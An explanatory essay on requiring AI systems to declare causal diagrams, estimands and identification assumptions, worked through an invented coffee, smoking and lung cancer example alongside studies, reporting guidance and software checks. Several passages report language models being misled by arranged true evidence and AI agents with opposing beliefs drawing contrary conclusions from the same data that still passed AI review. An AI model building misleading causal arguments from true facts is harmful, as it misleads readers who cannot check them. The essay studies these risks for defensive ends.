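# Requiring AI systems to declare causal diagrams so that non-experts can check their causal claims

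## How can true facts add up to a false causal claim?

A causal diagram uses arrows to link causes to their effects. Researchers in health science, economics and political science use these diagrams to set out what they assume when they infer a cause from data that did not come from an experiment. The method has roots in the geneticist Sewall Wright's path tracing. Epidemiologists took it up much more widely after Sander Greenland and colleagues published an article on it in 1999, according to *Causal diagrams to evaluate sources of bias*, a guide from the International Agency for Research on Cancer for panels that assess cancer hazards. Requiring AI systems to supply such a diagram with their causal claims is one proposed safeguard against arguments that state only true facts but reach a false causal conclusion.

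True facts can add up to a false causal claim when an association is mistaken for causation. Two things are associated when knowing one helps to predict the other. In *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, Bulbulia (2024) uses the definition that A causes Y if altering A would lead to a change in Y. Nobody can watch the same person drink coffee for thirty years and also abstain for the same thirty years, so researchers compare different people, and coffee drinkers may differ from non-drinkers in other ways that affect their health. A randomised experiment assigns the treatment by chance, which tends to balance all the other differences between the groups. For many important questions such an experiment is impractical, and the comparison has to rest on assumptions.

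### Coffee, smoking and lung cancer

In an invented population of 2,000 adults, half smoke. Of the 1,000 smokers, 800 drink coffee, compared with 200 of the 1,000 non-smokers. Among both coffee drinkers and non-drinkers, 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers get lung cancer.

| Group | People | Lung cancer cases | Cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers who drink coffee | 800 | 80 | 100 |
| Smokers who do not | 200 | 20 | 100 |
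| Non-smokers who drink coffee | 200 | 2 | 10 |
| Non-smokers who do not | 800 | 8 | 10 |
| **All coffee drinkers** | 1,000 | 82 | 82 |
| **All others** | 1,000 | 28 | 28 |

Lung cancer occurs in 82 of every 1,000 coffee drinkers and 28 of every 1,000 other people. Dividing the first risk by the second gives a risk ratio of 2.93. Someone could argue that coffee drinkers get lung cancer almost three times as often as other people, that the gap is far too large to be due to chance, and that coffee therefore causes lung cancer. Both premises are true, and anyone with the records can confirm them, but the conclusion is false. Smokers have a 10% risk whether or not they drink coffee, and non-smokers have a 1% risk either way, so the risk ratio is exactly 1 among smokers and among non-smokers. The overall ratio is 2.93 because 80% of the coffee drinkers smoke and only 20% of the others do. There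 would be 110 cases of lung cancer whether all 2,000 people drank coffee or none of them did.

Real data show much the same pattern. In *Coffee Consumption and Lung Cancer Risk*, Narita, Saito and colleagues (2018) followed about 87,000 Japanese adults for an average of 17 years. After adjusting for age and area, they found that men who drank five or more cups a day developed lung cancer at 1.88 times the rate of men who drank none. But 76.9% of the men who drank the most coffee smoked, compared with 43.4% of those who drank none. When the researchers also adjusted for smoking, the ratio fell to 1.14, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

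*Associations of coffee and tea consumption with lung cancer risk* (Zhu and colleagues, 2021) pooled data from 17 cohorts. Within each smoking group, people who drank at least two cups of coffee a day and no tea had higher rates of lung cancer than people who drank neither. Their rates were 1.30 times as high among current smokers, 1.49 times as high among former smokers and 1.35 times as high among people who had never smoked. Zhu and colleagues warn against treating these figures as causal, because a questionnaire about smoking can miss part of a person's exposure, including exposure to other people's smoke. Adjusting for a variable as recorded may therefore leave some of its influence in the results.

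### The example as a diagram

The invented example needs three variables and two arrows: one arrow from smoking to coffee and one from smoking to lung cancer.

Coffee ← Smoking → Lung cancer

The usual technical name for a causal diagram like this one is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. "Directed" means that each arrow points in only one direction, and "acyclic" means that following the arrows from a variable never leads back to it. The arrow from smoking to coffee stands for whatever leads smokers to drink more coffee. Leaving out an arrow between coffee and lung cancer means claiming that neither directly causes the other.

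Smoking is a confounder here, meaning a common cause of the supposed cause and the outcome, which makes the two correlate even if neither affects the other. The route from coffee back to smoking and on to lung cancer is a path, which is any unbroken sequence of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Only some paths transmit association. This one does, but the analyst can block it by adjusting for smoking, which means holding it constant, for instance by comparing smokers only with smokers and non-smokers only with non-smokers.

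Adjusting for more variables does not always improve an analysis, so a lay reader cannot judge one by counting the variables it held constant. One reason is that some variables are mediators, through which the cause produces its effect. IARC uses the example of red meat and colorectal cancer. If red meat raises body weight, and body weight raises the risk of cancer, then a study that holds body weight constant removes part of the effect it is trying to measure. If weight were the only route, the study would find no effect.

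True facts can also suggest a false causal claim when a researcher selects on a collider, a variable that two others both cause. Suppose skiing has no influence on cancer, but skiing accidents and cancer both put people in hospital. A researcher who looks only at hospital patients will find less cancer among the skiers, because many of them were admitted for skiing injuries instead. Skiing appears to protect against cancer only because the researcher selected on the collider, being in hospital. A collider blocks the path between its two causes unless the researcher adjusts for it, which opens the path and creates a false association.

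Which of these roles a variable plays depends on the arrows, and the numbers alone may not settle where the arrows go. Go back to the coffee table and suppose, implausibly, that coffee leads people to take up smoking:

Coffee → Smoking → Lung cancer

The figures in the table could be the same if coffee caused lung cancer by leading people to smoke. Smoking would then be a mediator, the ratio of 2.93 would correctly measure coffee's total effect, and adjusting for smoking would hide this harm. Choosing between the two diagrams requires knowledge from outside the table, such as which habit people usually acquire first. Feeney, Hartwig and Davies (2025), discussing a diagram of their own in *How to use directed acyclic graphs*, note that drawing a variable as a confounder states the researchers' assumption but does not prove it.

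Given a diagram, the analyst can attempt identification: showing that the causal quantity in question can be computed from the available kind of data if certain assumptions hold. Under the first coffee diagram the calculation is short. Half the population smokes, so the risk if everybody drank coffee is

(0.5 × 10%) + (0.5 × 1%) = 5.5%

and the risk if nobody did is the same sum with the same answer. The effect of coffee is zero, whereas the raw comparison of drinkers with non-drinkers gives a gap of 5.4 percentage points.

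Bulbulia lists three assumptions behind calculations like this. Within each smoking group, coffee drinkers and abstainers must be alike in everything else that affects their risk. Each group must also include both drinkers and abstainers, as in the table, which has 200 smokers who abstain and 200 non-smokers who drink coffee. Finally, "drinking coffee" must be defined precisely enough that the results for people who drank it show what would happen to others made to do the same. Bulbulia warns that someone who draws diagrams without understanding these assumptions may become falsely confident.

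### Why checking the premises does not catch the error

People usually check an argument by breaking it into statements and looking each one up. For the coffee argument, this confirms the rates, the size of the groups and the arithmetic. The error is in the step from the premises to the conclusion. That step depends on smoking, which the arguer never mentioned, so someone who checks only the arguer's statements will miss the error.

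A stricter checker might also test whether the conclusion follows logically from the premises. That would catch the argument above, since "coffee causes lung cancer" does not follow from a difference in rates. But the arguer can leave the conclusion out. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, point out that readers supply causal links on their own. When told that John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her, most people assume that the fight came first, and often that it contributed to the decision. If John had already decided before the fight, the sentence is literally true but misleading. Similarly, a logical test can't reject an argument that stops at "coffee drinkers get lung cancer three times as often", even though readers may infer that coffee is the cause.

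The parts of a claim, taken separately, may not convey everything the whole claim did. The literature surveyed in *Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (2026) contains no criterion for when splitting a claim into its smallest parts preserves its truth.

Health misinformation often reaches a false claim from an accurate finding. *Missci* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) uses fact-checkers' articles to reconstruct 184 arguments that misrepresent a scientific publication. Each argument starts from one accurate premise from the publication and reaches its claim through at least one fallacious step, with 2.4 on average. One example is the claim that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. The study behind it found that chloroquine reduced infection with a coronavirus, but it involved no human subjects and concerned a different coronavirus. Glockner and colleagues chose cases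 with this structure, so the collection cannot show how common it is among false claims in general.

According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), Jennifer Allen and two colleagues estimated that vaccine-sceptical stories not flagged by fact-checkers lowered Americans' intentions to get vaccinated 46 times as much as flagged misinformation did. The most-viewed story, with 54.9 million views, had a headline suggesting that a doctor had died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but the headline left readers to infer one. Flagged misinformation did more harm per view but drew only 0.3% of the views, so the factor of 46 reflects reach more than persuasive power.

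Coffee is an easy case because nearly everyone knows that smoking causes lung cancer and will eventually think to ask about it. If the claim were about an industrial solvent and kidney disease instead, most readers could not name the variable they should ask about. Such readers normally defer to experts. An AI system that disputes the expert consensus takes this option away, or at least asks them to set it aside. They can still check the citations without help.

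The citations behind a causal claim may well be accurate. Someone arguing that coffee causes lung cancer could cite *A systematic review and dose–response meta-analysis of prospective cohort studies* (Jabbari, Salari-Moghaddam and colleagues, 2024), which combined 14 cohorts and found a "significant positive association", with a risk ratio of 1.28 and a risk 6% higher for each additional daily cup. A reader who checked the reference would find those figures there. But to see that they leave open whether coffee causes the cancer, the reader would already have to know that confounding by smoking is the main worry in this literature and that statistical adjustment may not fully remove it.

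Having a second AI system check causal claims does not obviously help. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) found that true fragments arranged to mislead led 12 of 14 language models to accept unsupported conclusions more than 65% of the time. In *MisleadQA* (2026), six models received true but inapplicable passages that suggested wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly without them. The models gave the suggested wrong answer on an average of 29% of these questions, though one especially weak model accounts for a good part of that average.

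The proposal would therefore require an AI system that makes a causal claim to declare the exact effect it claims, a causal diagram, the confounders, and the assumptions under which its data support the claim. A reviewer with no expertise in the subject or in causal inference could then examine the inference itself, and ask why smoking is absent from the diagram or what justifies leaving two variables unconnected. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) proposes a similar requirement for researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks. The main objection is that a capable arguer can move the error into the choice of assumptions, where it may be just as hard to see. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), Miao, Pritchard and Zou gave AI agents opposing beliefs on questions such as whether coffee affects health. The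 agents drew divergent and often opposing conclusions from the same data, and 86% of their analyses passed an AI review for major methodological errors.

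## What would an AI have to declare, and what does that commit it to?

A declaration has five items: the estimand, the causal diagram, the named confounders, the adjustment set and the identification assumptions. Suppose the invented coffee study ran for twenty years and counted anyone who drank at least a cup a day as a coffee drinker. An AI system using the study could declare the following.

| Item | Entry for the coffee example |
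|---|---|
| Estimand | The difference in twenty-year lung cancer risk among these 2,000 adults if all of them drank coffee daily, compared with none of them |
| Causal diagram | Smoking → Coffee; Smoking → Lung cancer; Coffee → Lung cancer |
| Confounders | Measured: smoking. Unmeasured: none |
| Adjustment set | Smoking |
| Identification assumptions | Exchangeability, positivity and consistency, given smoking |

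### The estimand

The estimand is the exact causal quantity claimed, which specifies a change, the people it affects, and what it is compared with. "Coffee causes lung cancer" leaves all three open. Feeney and colleagues make a similar question, whether heavy drinking kills people, answerable by narrowing it to the effect of diagnosed alcohol use disorder on the risk of dying within five years, among UK adults with the disorder, compared with their risk if they had not had it.

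The risk depends on which people are counted. Under the declared diagram, the risk among all 2,000 adults would be 5.5% whether they all drank coffee or none did. Among the 1,000 who actually drink coffee, the risk is higher because 800 of them smoke, but it would still be the same 8.2% with or without coffee. Someone who never specified the estimand could compare 8.2% with 5.5% and present the difference as harm caused by coffee.

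The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes the two kinds of risk. P(y | x) is the probability of outcome y among people who happen to have x. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if somebody gave x to everyone. When x is coffee and y is lung cancer, P(y | x) is 8.2% and P(y | do(x)) is 5.5%. The estimand in the table is the difference between P(y | do(coffee)) and P(y | do(no coffee)).

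### The diagram and its missing arrows

In the textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), Hernán and Robins read an arrow as the claim that one variable directly affects another in at least one person. "Directly" means not through any other variable in the diagram. The arrow does not show how large the effect is, or whether it is harmful or protective. A missing arrow is the much stronger claim that there is no direct effect on anyone in the population, so a single affected person would refute it.

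The number of such claims grows quickly as variables are added. A diagram with n variables has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 5 variables make 10 pairs and 12 make 66. An AI that connects 12 variables with 20 arrows makes 46 claims of no direct effect, quite possibly without writing a sentence about any of them.

A causal diagram has to include every common cause of any two of its variables, even one that nobody measured, so leaving a variable out also amounts to claiming that it is not such a cause. The coffee declaration has an arrow between every pair of its three variables, so its strongest claim is that nothing outside the diagram, such as income or dusty work, affects both coffee drinking and lung cancer.

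An AI estimating coffee's effect on lung cancer should draw an arrow from coffee to lung cancer, even though the simplest coffee diagram has none, because leaving it out would assume there is no effect. The arrow is best read as "there may be an effect", with its size left to the data. Feeney and colleagues relay similar advice for other arrows, which is to assume one between every two variables unless there is a strong reason not to. In their worked example, the research team first drew no arrow from socioeconomic position to death, then added one because position could easily affect survival by routes the diagram did not show. But only missing arrows imply patterns that data could contradict, so a diagram that joins every pair of variables can't be tested against data.

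Drawing the arrows also forces a choice that ordinary sentences let a writer avoid. Take "diet accounts for the link between heavy drinking and death", which has the common form "W accounts for the link". It could mean that people with poor diets tend to drink more and also tend to die earlier:

Drinking ← Diet → Death

It could equally mean that heavy drinkers come to eat badly, and that the bad food kills them:

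Drinking → Diet → Death

Diet may influence both drinking and the risk of death, in which case drinking itself may be harmless. Alternatively, drinking may worsen people's diets and cause deaths that way. Feeney and colleagues use both structures, with diet quality as a confounder in one diagram and fast food as a mediator in another. An AI that describes the relationship only in a sentence can retreat from either reading when challenged. Once it draws an arrow between diet and drinking, it commits to one reading, and a nutritionist can say that the arrow points the wrong way.

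### Confounders and the adjustment set

The declaration has to name the confounders the study did not measure as well as those it did. An AI that starts from a spreadsheet may draw only the variables recorded in it. Feeney and colleagues call such diagrams inadequate, because a diagram limited to measured variables can never show that an important one is missing.

An AI that declares an unmeasured confounder may still be able to support its causal claim. In one diagram, socioeconomic position affects drinking and, apart from any effect through drinking, affects death only through sedentary work. An analyst who has no data on socioeconomic position can adjust for sedentary work instead. In another diagram, diet quality affects drinking and death directly, and no other variable can be adjusted for in its place. If the study did not record diet, the analyst has to find new data or estimate how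 much bias omitting it could cause.

Pearl's back-door criterion settles which variables will do. A back-door path is a path between the cause and the outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into the cause. A set of variables Z satisfies the criterion if:

- Z contains nothing that the cause affects, directly or indirectly; and
- adjusting for Z leaves every back-door path blocked.

A path is blocked if Z includes a variable on it that is not a collider on that path. It is also blocked if it contains a collider and Z includes neither that collider nor anything the collider affects.

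In the declared coffee diagram, the only back-door path runs through smoking. Adjusting for smoking blocks that path, and coffee does not affect smoking, so smoking satisfies the back-door criterion. If the arrow ran from coffee to smoking instead, no arrow would point into coffee and there would be no back-door path to block. The right adjustment set would then be empty, and adjusting for smoking would violate the criterion because coffee affects smoking.

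The criterion also catches mistakes that look like caution. *Causal Inference* has an example about physical activity and cervical cancer, with a smear test as the tempting variable to adjust for. Health-conscious people exercise more and have more smear tests, and a pre-cancerous lesion affects both the test and the later cancer:

Activity ← Health-consciousness → Smear test ← Lesion → Cancer

The smear test is a collider on this path, so adjusting for it would create a false association between exercise and cancer.

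Once a set satisfies the criterion, the adjustment formula gives the causal quantity:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

The analyst takes the risk among people with x in each group z, weights it by that group's share of the whole population, and adds up the results. With half the population in each smoking group, this gives the 5.5% risk for coffee drinking and for abstaining alike. The raw risk among coffee drinkers comes from almost the same sum. The only difference is that it weights each group by its share of the coffee drinkers:

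P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x) = (0.8 × 10%) + (0.2 × 1%) = 8.2%

For abstainers, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, and the result is 2.8%. The apparent effect of coffee comes entirely from the difference in weights.

### Exchangeability, positivity and consistency

The formula contains only things that a study can observe, while the estimand concerns what would happen if people's behaviour changed. The three assumptions on Bulbulia's list connect them. Write Yˣ for the outcome a person would have if someone set their coffee drinking to x. The derivation then runs:

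P(Yˣ = 1) = Σ_z P(Yˣ = 1 | z) P(z)

= Σ_z P(Yˣ = 1 | x, z) P(z)

= Σ_z P(Y = 1 | x, z) P(z)

The first line just splits the population into smokers and non-smokers. Moving to the second line requires exchangeability, which means that among people with the same z, those who have x and those who do not would have the same risk if all of them had x. In symbols, Yˣ is independent of X given Z.

No data can confirm this, because nobody observes what would have happened to the abstainers if they had drunk coffee. *Causal Inference* illustrates the danger with heart transplants. Researchers might adjust for how ill the patients were without knowing that surgeons preferred to give hearts to non-smokers. The transplant patients would then do better partly because fewer of them smoked. Recording smoking would fix that problem but would not rule out another difference that nobody had thought of. "Unmeasured: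 none" is therefore the entry in the coffee declaration that most needs defending.

The second line also requires positivity, P(x | z) > 0 for every group z in the population. The coffee data meet this condition, since both smoking groups include drinkers and abstainers. If every smoker drank coffee, the study would contain no information about smokers who abstain, and the formula would be missing a value it needs. This is the easiest of the three assumptions to check, because anyone with the data can look for smoking groups with no drinkers or no abstainers.

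The last line assumes consistency, which means that people who actually had x got the outcome they would have had if someone had given them x. This requires x to be a definite thing to do. "Drink at least one cup a day for twenty years" comes fairly close. Hernán and Robins use obesity as an example of a state that is often too loosely defined for a causal estimate. People gain weight for different reasons, and those reasons may have different effects on the heart.

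A diagram cannot verify consistency or positivity, as Feeney and colleagues point out, so an AI has to declare both separately.

### What existing guidance asks of researchers

Medical researchers already have guidance that covers most of these items. Feeney and colleagues set out seven steps, which start with the question and the population. Researchers then list everything that causes the exposure, the outcome or entry into the study, and revise the diagram with other experts until they agree. Ideally, they choose data and methods only after that. They then plan analyses of whatever they could not measure, and publish the diagram with the results. An accompanying checklist covers whether the researchers have given good reasons for the variables and connections they left out. Feeney and colleagues also recommend registering the diagram before the analysis, so that nobody can redraw it to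 suit the results. An AI that writes its declaration after seeing the data could still fit its diagram to the results.

A second set of guidance, the TARGET statement, covers similar material without a diagram. Cashin, Hansford and colleagues set it out in *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*, and JAMA and the BMJ published it in September 2025. A target trial is the randomised experiment that researchers would run if they could. Authors who follow the 21-item TARGET checklist describe that trial and explain how they imitated each part of it with their data. They must state the causal effect they are after, the assumptions needed to identify it, and the variables on which those assumptions depend.

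Under TARGET, researchers should also report when follow-up starts, which a simple diagram can easily leave out. Suppose a study classes people as long-term coffee drinkers once they have drunk coffee for ten years, but counts their survival from the first cup. Nobody in that group can have died during those ten years, so coffee will seem to prolong life. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) reports that 70% of a representative sample of 200 observational drug studies from 2022 had at least one bias caused by the researchers' own design choices. This kind of timing error is a well-known example of such a bias. An AI's estimand should therefore specify when follow-up starts.

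Lumbard (2025), in *Raising the bar for causal inference*, announced that PLOS Medicine would make the TARGET checklist compulsory for studies of this type after a six-month transition. Authors must give the page where they address each item, and editors may reject a paper that omits essential ones. Lumbard also warns against treating the checklist as a quality score. The same caution applies to an AI's declaration, which can be complete and still be wrong.

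### Causal-Audit, a system that draws its own diagram

Lan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-Audit*, built a system that makes a language model draw a causal graph before it answers. The questions ask whether a change in one thing makes another more or less likely, and they come with no background text. The system works in four stages:

1. It extracts the supposed cause and the outcome from the question.
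2. It asks the model for up to three direct effects of the cause, keeps the two candidates that seem most likely to lead towards the outcome, and repeats the process up to four steps out.
3. It picks out chains that run from the cause to the outcome. The model then rates each link between 0 and 1 according to whether removing or reversing the first variable would change the second. The system multiplies the ratings and discards any chain that scores below 0.6. It also drops chains that contradict the question's premise.
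4. It weighs the remaining chains that point to "more" against those that point to "less". If they are weak or in conflict, it shows them to the model and lets the model decide.

Lan and colleagues tested the system on 200 medical questions, 212 science questions and 100 general ones, using three small language models with seven or eight billion parameters. It got between 60% and 87% of answers right, and beat direct answers and three other ways of prompting in all nine combinations of model and question set. Its lead over the best alternative ranged from 1 to 28.5 percentage points. Some of the alternatives did poorly. One model that answered directly got 31% of the science questions right, when guessing between the two possible answers would get about 50%. The scores also count the best of several attempts, so it is hard to tell from them how accurate the system would be in everyday use.

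The coffee example shows how far this falls short of a full declaration. Causal-Audit builds its graph forwards from the cause, so it looks for what coffee drinking affects but not for what affects coffee drinking, and would probably miss smoking. Lan and colleagues left out questions whose correct answer was "no effect", which is the correct answer for coffee. They also labelled the medical questions by association, so "more" counted as correct if a disease was sufficiently more common among patients with some feature. By that rule, an AI that blamed coffee for lung cancer would be marked correct. Causal-Audit also states no adjustment set, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it does not perform formal identification.

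The paper's own worked example contains an error that the audit missed. A patient reports no new fatigue or muscle aches, and the question is whether this makes Chagas disease, a parasitic infection, more or less likely. The system correctly answers "less". But one of the chains behind that answer runs from the lack of symptoms to more risk factors for Chagas disease, then to a higher probability of infection, and then to a *lower* probability of Chagas disease. The links that the system kept had ratings of roughly 0.9 to 1.0. The question also reverses cause and effect, since the disease produces the symptoms. Still, a reader with no medical training can spot the bad link, because being infected does not make the infection less likely. If the system had given only its answer, nobody could have found the mistake.

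### The case for making assumptions explicit

Pearl, Hernán and Robins, who are among the best-known advocates of stating causal assumptions openly, argue that no one can draw a causal conclusion from observational data without assumptions, so an argument that declares none still relies on some. *Causal Inference* illustrates this with a table of 20 heart patients. The death rate is 54% among those who had a transplant and 43% among those who did not, but after adjustment for how ill they were, the risk ratio is exactly 1. If doctors had assigned the transplants at random within each level of illness, 1 would be the true ratio. If the same 20 rows came from ordinary medical records, the true ratio could be below 1, above 1 or equal to 1, depending on how other risk factors were spread between the groups.

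On this view, an AI that declares no diagram still makes the same kind of assumptions as one that does, but reviewers can't check them. Objecting that a declared diagram is "only assumptions" is therefore a mistake. Feeney and colleagues similarly argue to journal editors that many papers take a causal structure for granted, and that a diagram lets readers judge whether that structure is plausible.

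Advocates also argue that a diagram shows people where they disagree. Two people who accept the same diagram must agree on whether a proposed adjustment set satisfies the back-door criterion, because the arrows determine the answer. If they still disagree about what to adjust for, one of them has made a mistake that the other can point out. If they disagree about the diagram itself, the dispute must be about a particular arrow, a missing arrow or a missing variable, and they can look for evidence about that.

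Naming a confounder can even help readers work out which way an estimate is likely to be wrong. Hernán and Robins imagine a study in which transplant patients die at 0.6 times the rate of other patients, and a critic who suspects that smoking confounds the result. If smokers are less likely to get a transplant and more likely to die, the transplant group contains fewer smokers and the study exaggerates the benefit. Adjusting for smoking should raise the ratio, perhaps to 0.7. The critic's objection is then specific enough to test, although at 0.7 the transplant would still appear to help.

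All of this works best when someone in the dispute knows the subject. Hernán and Robins introduce the back-door criterion by supposing that the analyst already has the true diagram, perhaps from expert knowledge or from "an omniscient god". They also say that the conclusions are valid only if the expert knowledge is correct. Researchers can supply that knowledge for one another, but a reviewer with no expertise has to get it from somewhere else. The most convenient source is the AI that drew the diagram, which is also the least independent one.

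## Which declarations can be checked against data or by software?

A reviewer can check parts of a declaration without consulting an expert or trusting the AI. Software can check the items that follow from others by fixed rules. Other items have implications that the data can contradict. The rest depend on knowledge from outside the study.

| Means of checking | Questions |
|---|---|
| Software | Does the diagram contain a loop? Does the adjustment set satisfy the back-door criterion? Did the analysis actually adjust for that set? |
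| Data | Does every group include people with and without the supposed cause? Do the patterns that the missing arrows imply hold? |
| Outside knowledge | Do the arrows point the right way? Does the diagram omit a confounder? Is the supposed cause definite enough for consistency? |

### What software can settle

DAGitty is a free program for drawing and analysing causal diagrams in a web browser. *Drawing and Analyzing Causal DAGs with DAGitty* (Textor, 2020) explains how to use it. Typing "smoking -> {coffee cancer}" produces both arrows of the simplest coffee diagram. The user then marks the supposed cause, the outcome and any unmeasured variables. DAGitty colours open causal paths green and open biasing paths red, and lists the adjustment sets that would remove the bias without including any unnecessary variables. A reviewer could copy in an AI's diagram, mark the declared adjustment set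 as adjusted, and look for red arrows. If the set includes a mediator, DAGitty reports that no valid adjustment set exists.

The reviewer also needs the analysis code to check whether the analysis used the declared set. DAGassist, a package for the statistical language R, compares the code with the diagram. In its guide's example about how education affects the number of children people have, the regression adjusts for eleven variables. DAGassist flags four of them as "bad controls" (birth control, income, marriage and job stability), all of which are mediators in the declared diagram. With all eleven variables in the regression, each extra year of education is associated with 0.122 fewer children. With only the six confounders, the figure is 0.080, about a third smaller.

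These software checks can show that an analysis contradicts its own diagram, but not whether the diagram is right. If the diagram instead had an arrow from marriage to education, on the grounds that some people leave school when they marry, marriage would be a confounder and the same software would list it as a necessary control.

### How missing arrows lead to predictions

Data can sometimes show that a diagram is wrong, because missing arrows imply that certain variables are unrelated. The rule for working out which ones is d-separation, where the "d" stands for "directional". It blocks paths in the same way as the back-door criterion, but it applies to every path between any two variables:

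1. Choose two variables that no arrow joins, and a set Z of variables to hold constant. Z can be empty.
2. Trace every path between the two variables, whichever way the arrows point.
3. Check whether something blocks each path: either a variable in Z that is not a collider, or a collider that Z leaves out along with everything it affects.
4. If every path is blocked, the two variables are d-separated given Z.

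When a set of variables Z d-separates two other variables, the diagram implies that the two are independent given Z. This means that among people who are alike on everything in Z, knowing one of the two variables does not help to predict the other.

The smear-test example shows how the prediction changes with Z. Suppose exercise has no effect on cervical cancer, so that the only path between them is this one:

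Activity ← Health-consciousness → Smear test ← Lesion → Cancer

If Z is empty, the smear test blocks the path because it is a collider, so exercise and cancer should be unrelated. If Z contains only the smear test, the path is open and the diagram no longer predicts independence. Adding the lesion to Z blocks the path again, so exercise and cancer should be unrelated among women with the same test result and lesion status. Anyone with the records could check both predictions of independence.

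The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) credits Verma and Pearl with the theorem that d-separation implies independence. So if the data show a clear association where a diagram predicts none, something in the diagram must be wrong. But two variables can be unrelated in the data even though one causes the other. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) gives an example in which one variable affects another by two routes whose effects cancel exactly. Researchers who infer a missing arrow from a missing association have to assume that no such cancellation has occurred, an assumption known as faithfulness.

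A causal diagram can imply thousands of independences between variables, but most follow from a few. One diagram in *Testing Causal Models with Hidden Variables in Polynomial Delay via Conditional Independencies* (2024) implies 35,787 independences, and testing 11 of them is enough. The drawing program DAGitty automatically lists the independences that can be tested. Pitts and Fowler (2024), in *Comparison of open-source software for producing directed acyclic graphs*, reviewed five common drawing programs and found this feature only in DAGitty and in ggdag, which uses DAGitty's algorithms.

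### Three diagrams and one table

The table of data on coffee, smoking and lung cancer can be used to test three diagrams, in which smoking is a confounder, a mediator or a collider. In the collider diagram, both coffee and lung cancer lead people to smoke. This is implausible, but the diagram makes a different prediction from the other two.

| Diagram | Predicted independence | Risks in the table | Coffee's total effect (risk ratio) |
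|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee ← Smoking → Lung cancer | Coffee and cancer, given smoking | Smokers 10% and 10%, non-smokers 1% and 1%: holds | 1 |
| Coffee → Smoking → Lung cancer | Coffee and cancer, given smoking | The same figures: holds | 2.93 |
| Coffee → Smoking ← Lung cancer | Coffee and cancer, with nothing held constant | Drinkers 8.2%, abstainers 2.8%: fails | 1 |

The table refutes the collider diagram, which implies that coffee and lung cancer are unrelated. If they were, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a million samples of 2,000 people. In a study of 200 people with the same proportions, the gap would be about eight cases against three, which could easily be chance, so the data would not rule out the collider diagram. Passing these tests in a small study is therefore only weak evidence for a diagram. Averin and colleagues add that the tests get weaker as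 more variables are held constant.

Refuting a diagram does not refute every conclusion drawn from it. The collider diagram does not fit the data, but like the confounder diagram, it implies that coffee does not cause lung cancer.

The confounder and mediator diagrams both pass, although they imply very different effects of coffee. More data would not help to choose between them because they make the same prediction. Two million records with these proportions would fit both equally well.

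Diagrams that imply exactly the same independences are called Markov equivalent. *Equivalence class selection of categorical graphical models* (2021) gives Verma and Pearl's criterion for equivalence, which is that two diagrams join the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not joined to each other. The confounder and mediator diagrams are equivalent because both join coffee to smoking and smoking to cancer, and neither has a collider. The collider diagram joins the same pairs but is not equivalent to the other two because it has a collider at smoking.

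Observation alone cannot separate equivalent diagrams when the data sort people into categories, as the coffee table does. With other kinds of data, researchers can sometimes separate them by making further assumptions, such as about how the random variation is distributed. *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Inferring Causal Structure* (2021) points out that experiments can also help. If researchers assigned coffee at random and the coffee group then took up smoking more often, that would directly support the arrow from coffee to smoking.

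A reviewer can generate the diagrams equivalent to a declared one using an R version of DAGitty, documented in *Graphical Analysis of Structural Causal Models* (Textor, van der Zander and Ankan, 2023). If the claimed effect is absent from one of these diagrams, the data cannot support the claim over that alternative, and the AI needs to give another reason for its choice of arrows.

### Testing larger diagrams

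A diagram with many variables may imply dozens of independences, and some of them will probably fail even if the diagram is right. *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2023) examined three datasets for which experts broadly agree on the diagram or researchers have a good working version. At the threshold used, about 5% of the tests should fail by chance. The actual failure rates were 8% for a network of proteins in human immune cells, 22% for a cloud-computing system and 50% for data on cars and their fuel consumption. Some of these failures could be due to unmeasured confounders or to the tests themselves, since no general-purpose independence test has a guaranteed rate of false alarms. A reviewer therefore could not tell whether an AI's diagram was wrong just from learning that it had failed a fifth of its tests.

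Eulig and colleagues therefore compare the diagram with random ones. They keep the pattern of arrows and shuffle the names of the variables, so that "smoking" might end up where "coffee" was. They do this many times and count the failed predictions for each shuffled diagram. If more than 5% of the shuffled diagrams have no more failed predictions than the original, they treat the original as falsified. All three accepted diagrams met this standard, including the one that failed half its tests.

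The method also measures whether a diagram is specific enough to test, by counting how many shuffled versions are Markov equivalent to the original. The simplest coffee diagram is not specific enough for the test to falsify it, whatever the data show. There are six ways to arrange its three names, and two of them put smoking in the middle, so a third of the shuffled versions make the same prediction as the original.

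To measure the test's power, Eulig and colleagues simulated experts who knew the arrows among some of the variables and guessed the rest. In artificial data with 10 to 30 variables, the test on average falsified the diagram when the expert knew the arrows among at most 60% of the variables. In the three real datasets, it did so when the expert knew the arrows among at most 80%. A mostly correct diagram can therefore pass with several wrong arrows, and one reversed arrow was enough to change the answer about coffee. Eulig and colleagues call a diagram that passes "corroborated (but not verified)".

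Orchard, Faller and Janzing (2026), in *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events*, test the stricter hypothesis that a diagram is the true one, using severe faults such as a sudden slowdown in an online service. Weak disturbances rarely cause strong ones, so a diagram is suspect if it attributes a severe fault to a part of the system that was behaving almost normally. Engineers often take a map of which services call which others, reverse the arrows, and treat the result as a causal diagram. On one cloud-computing dataset, such a diagram did better than random in every scenario under the shuffling test. But Orchard and colleagues' tests rejected it more often than false alarms would explain, and for almost every fault when traffic was heavy.

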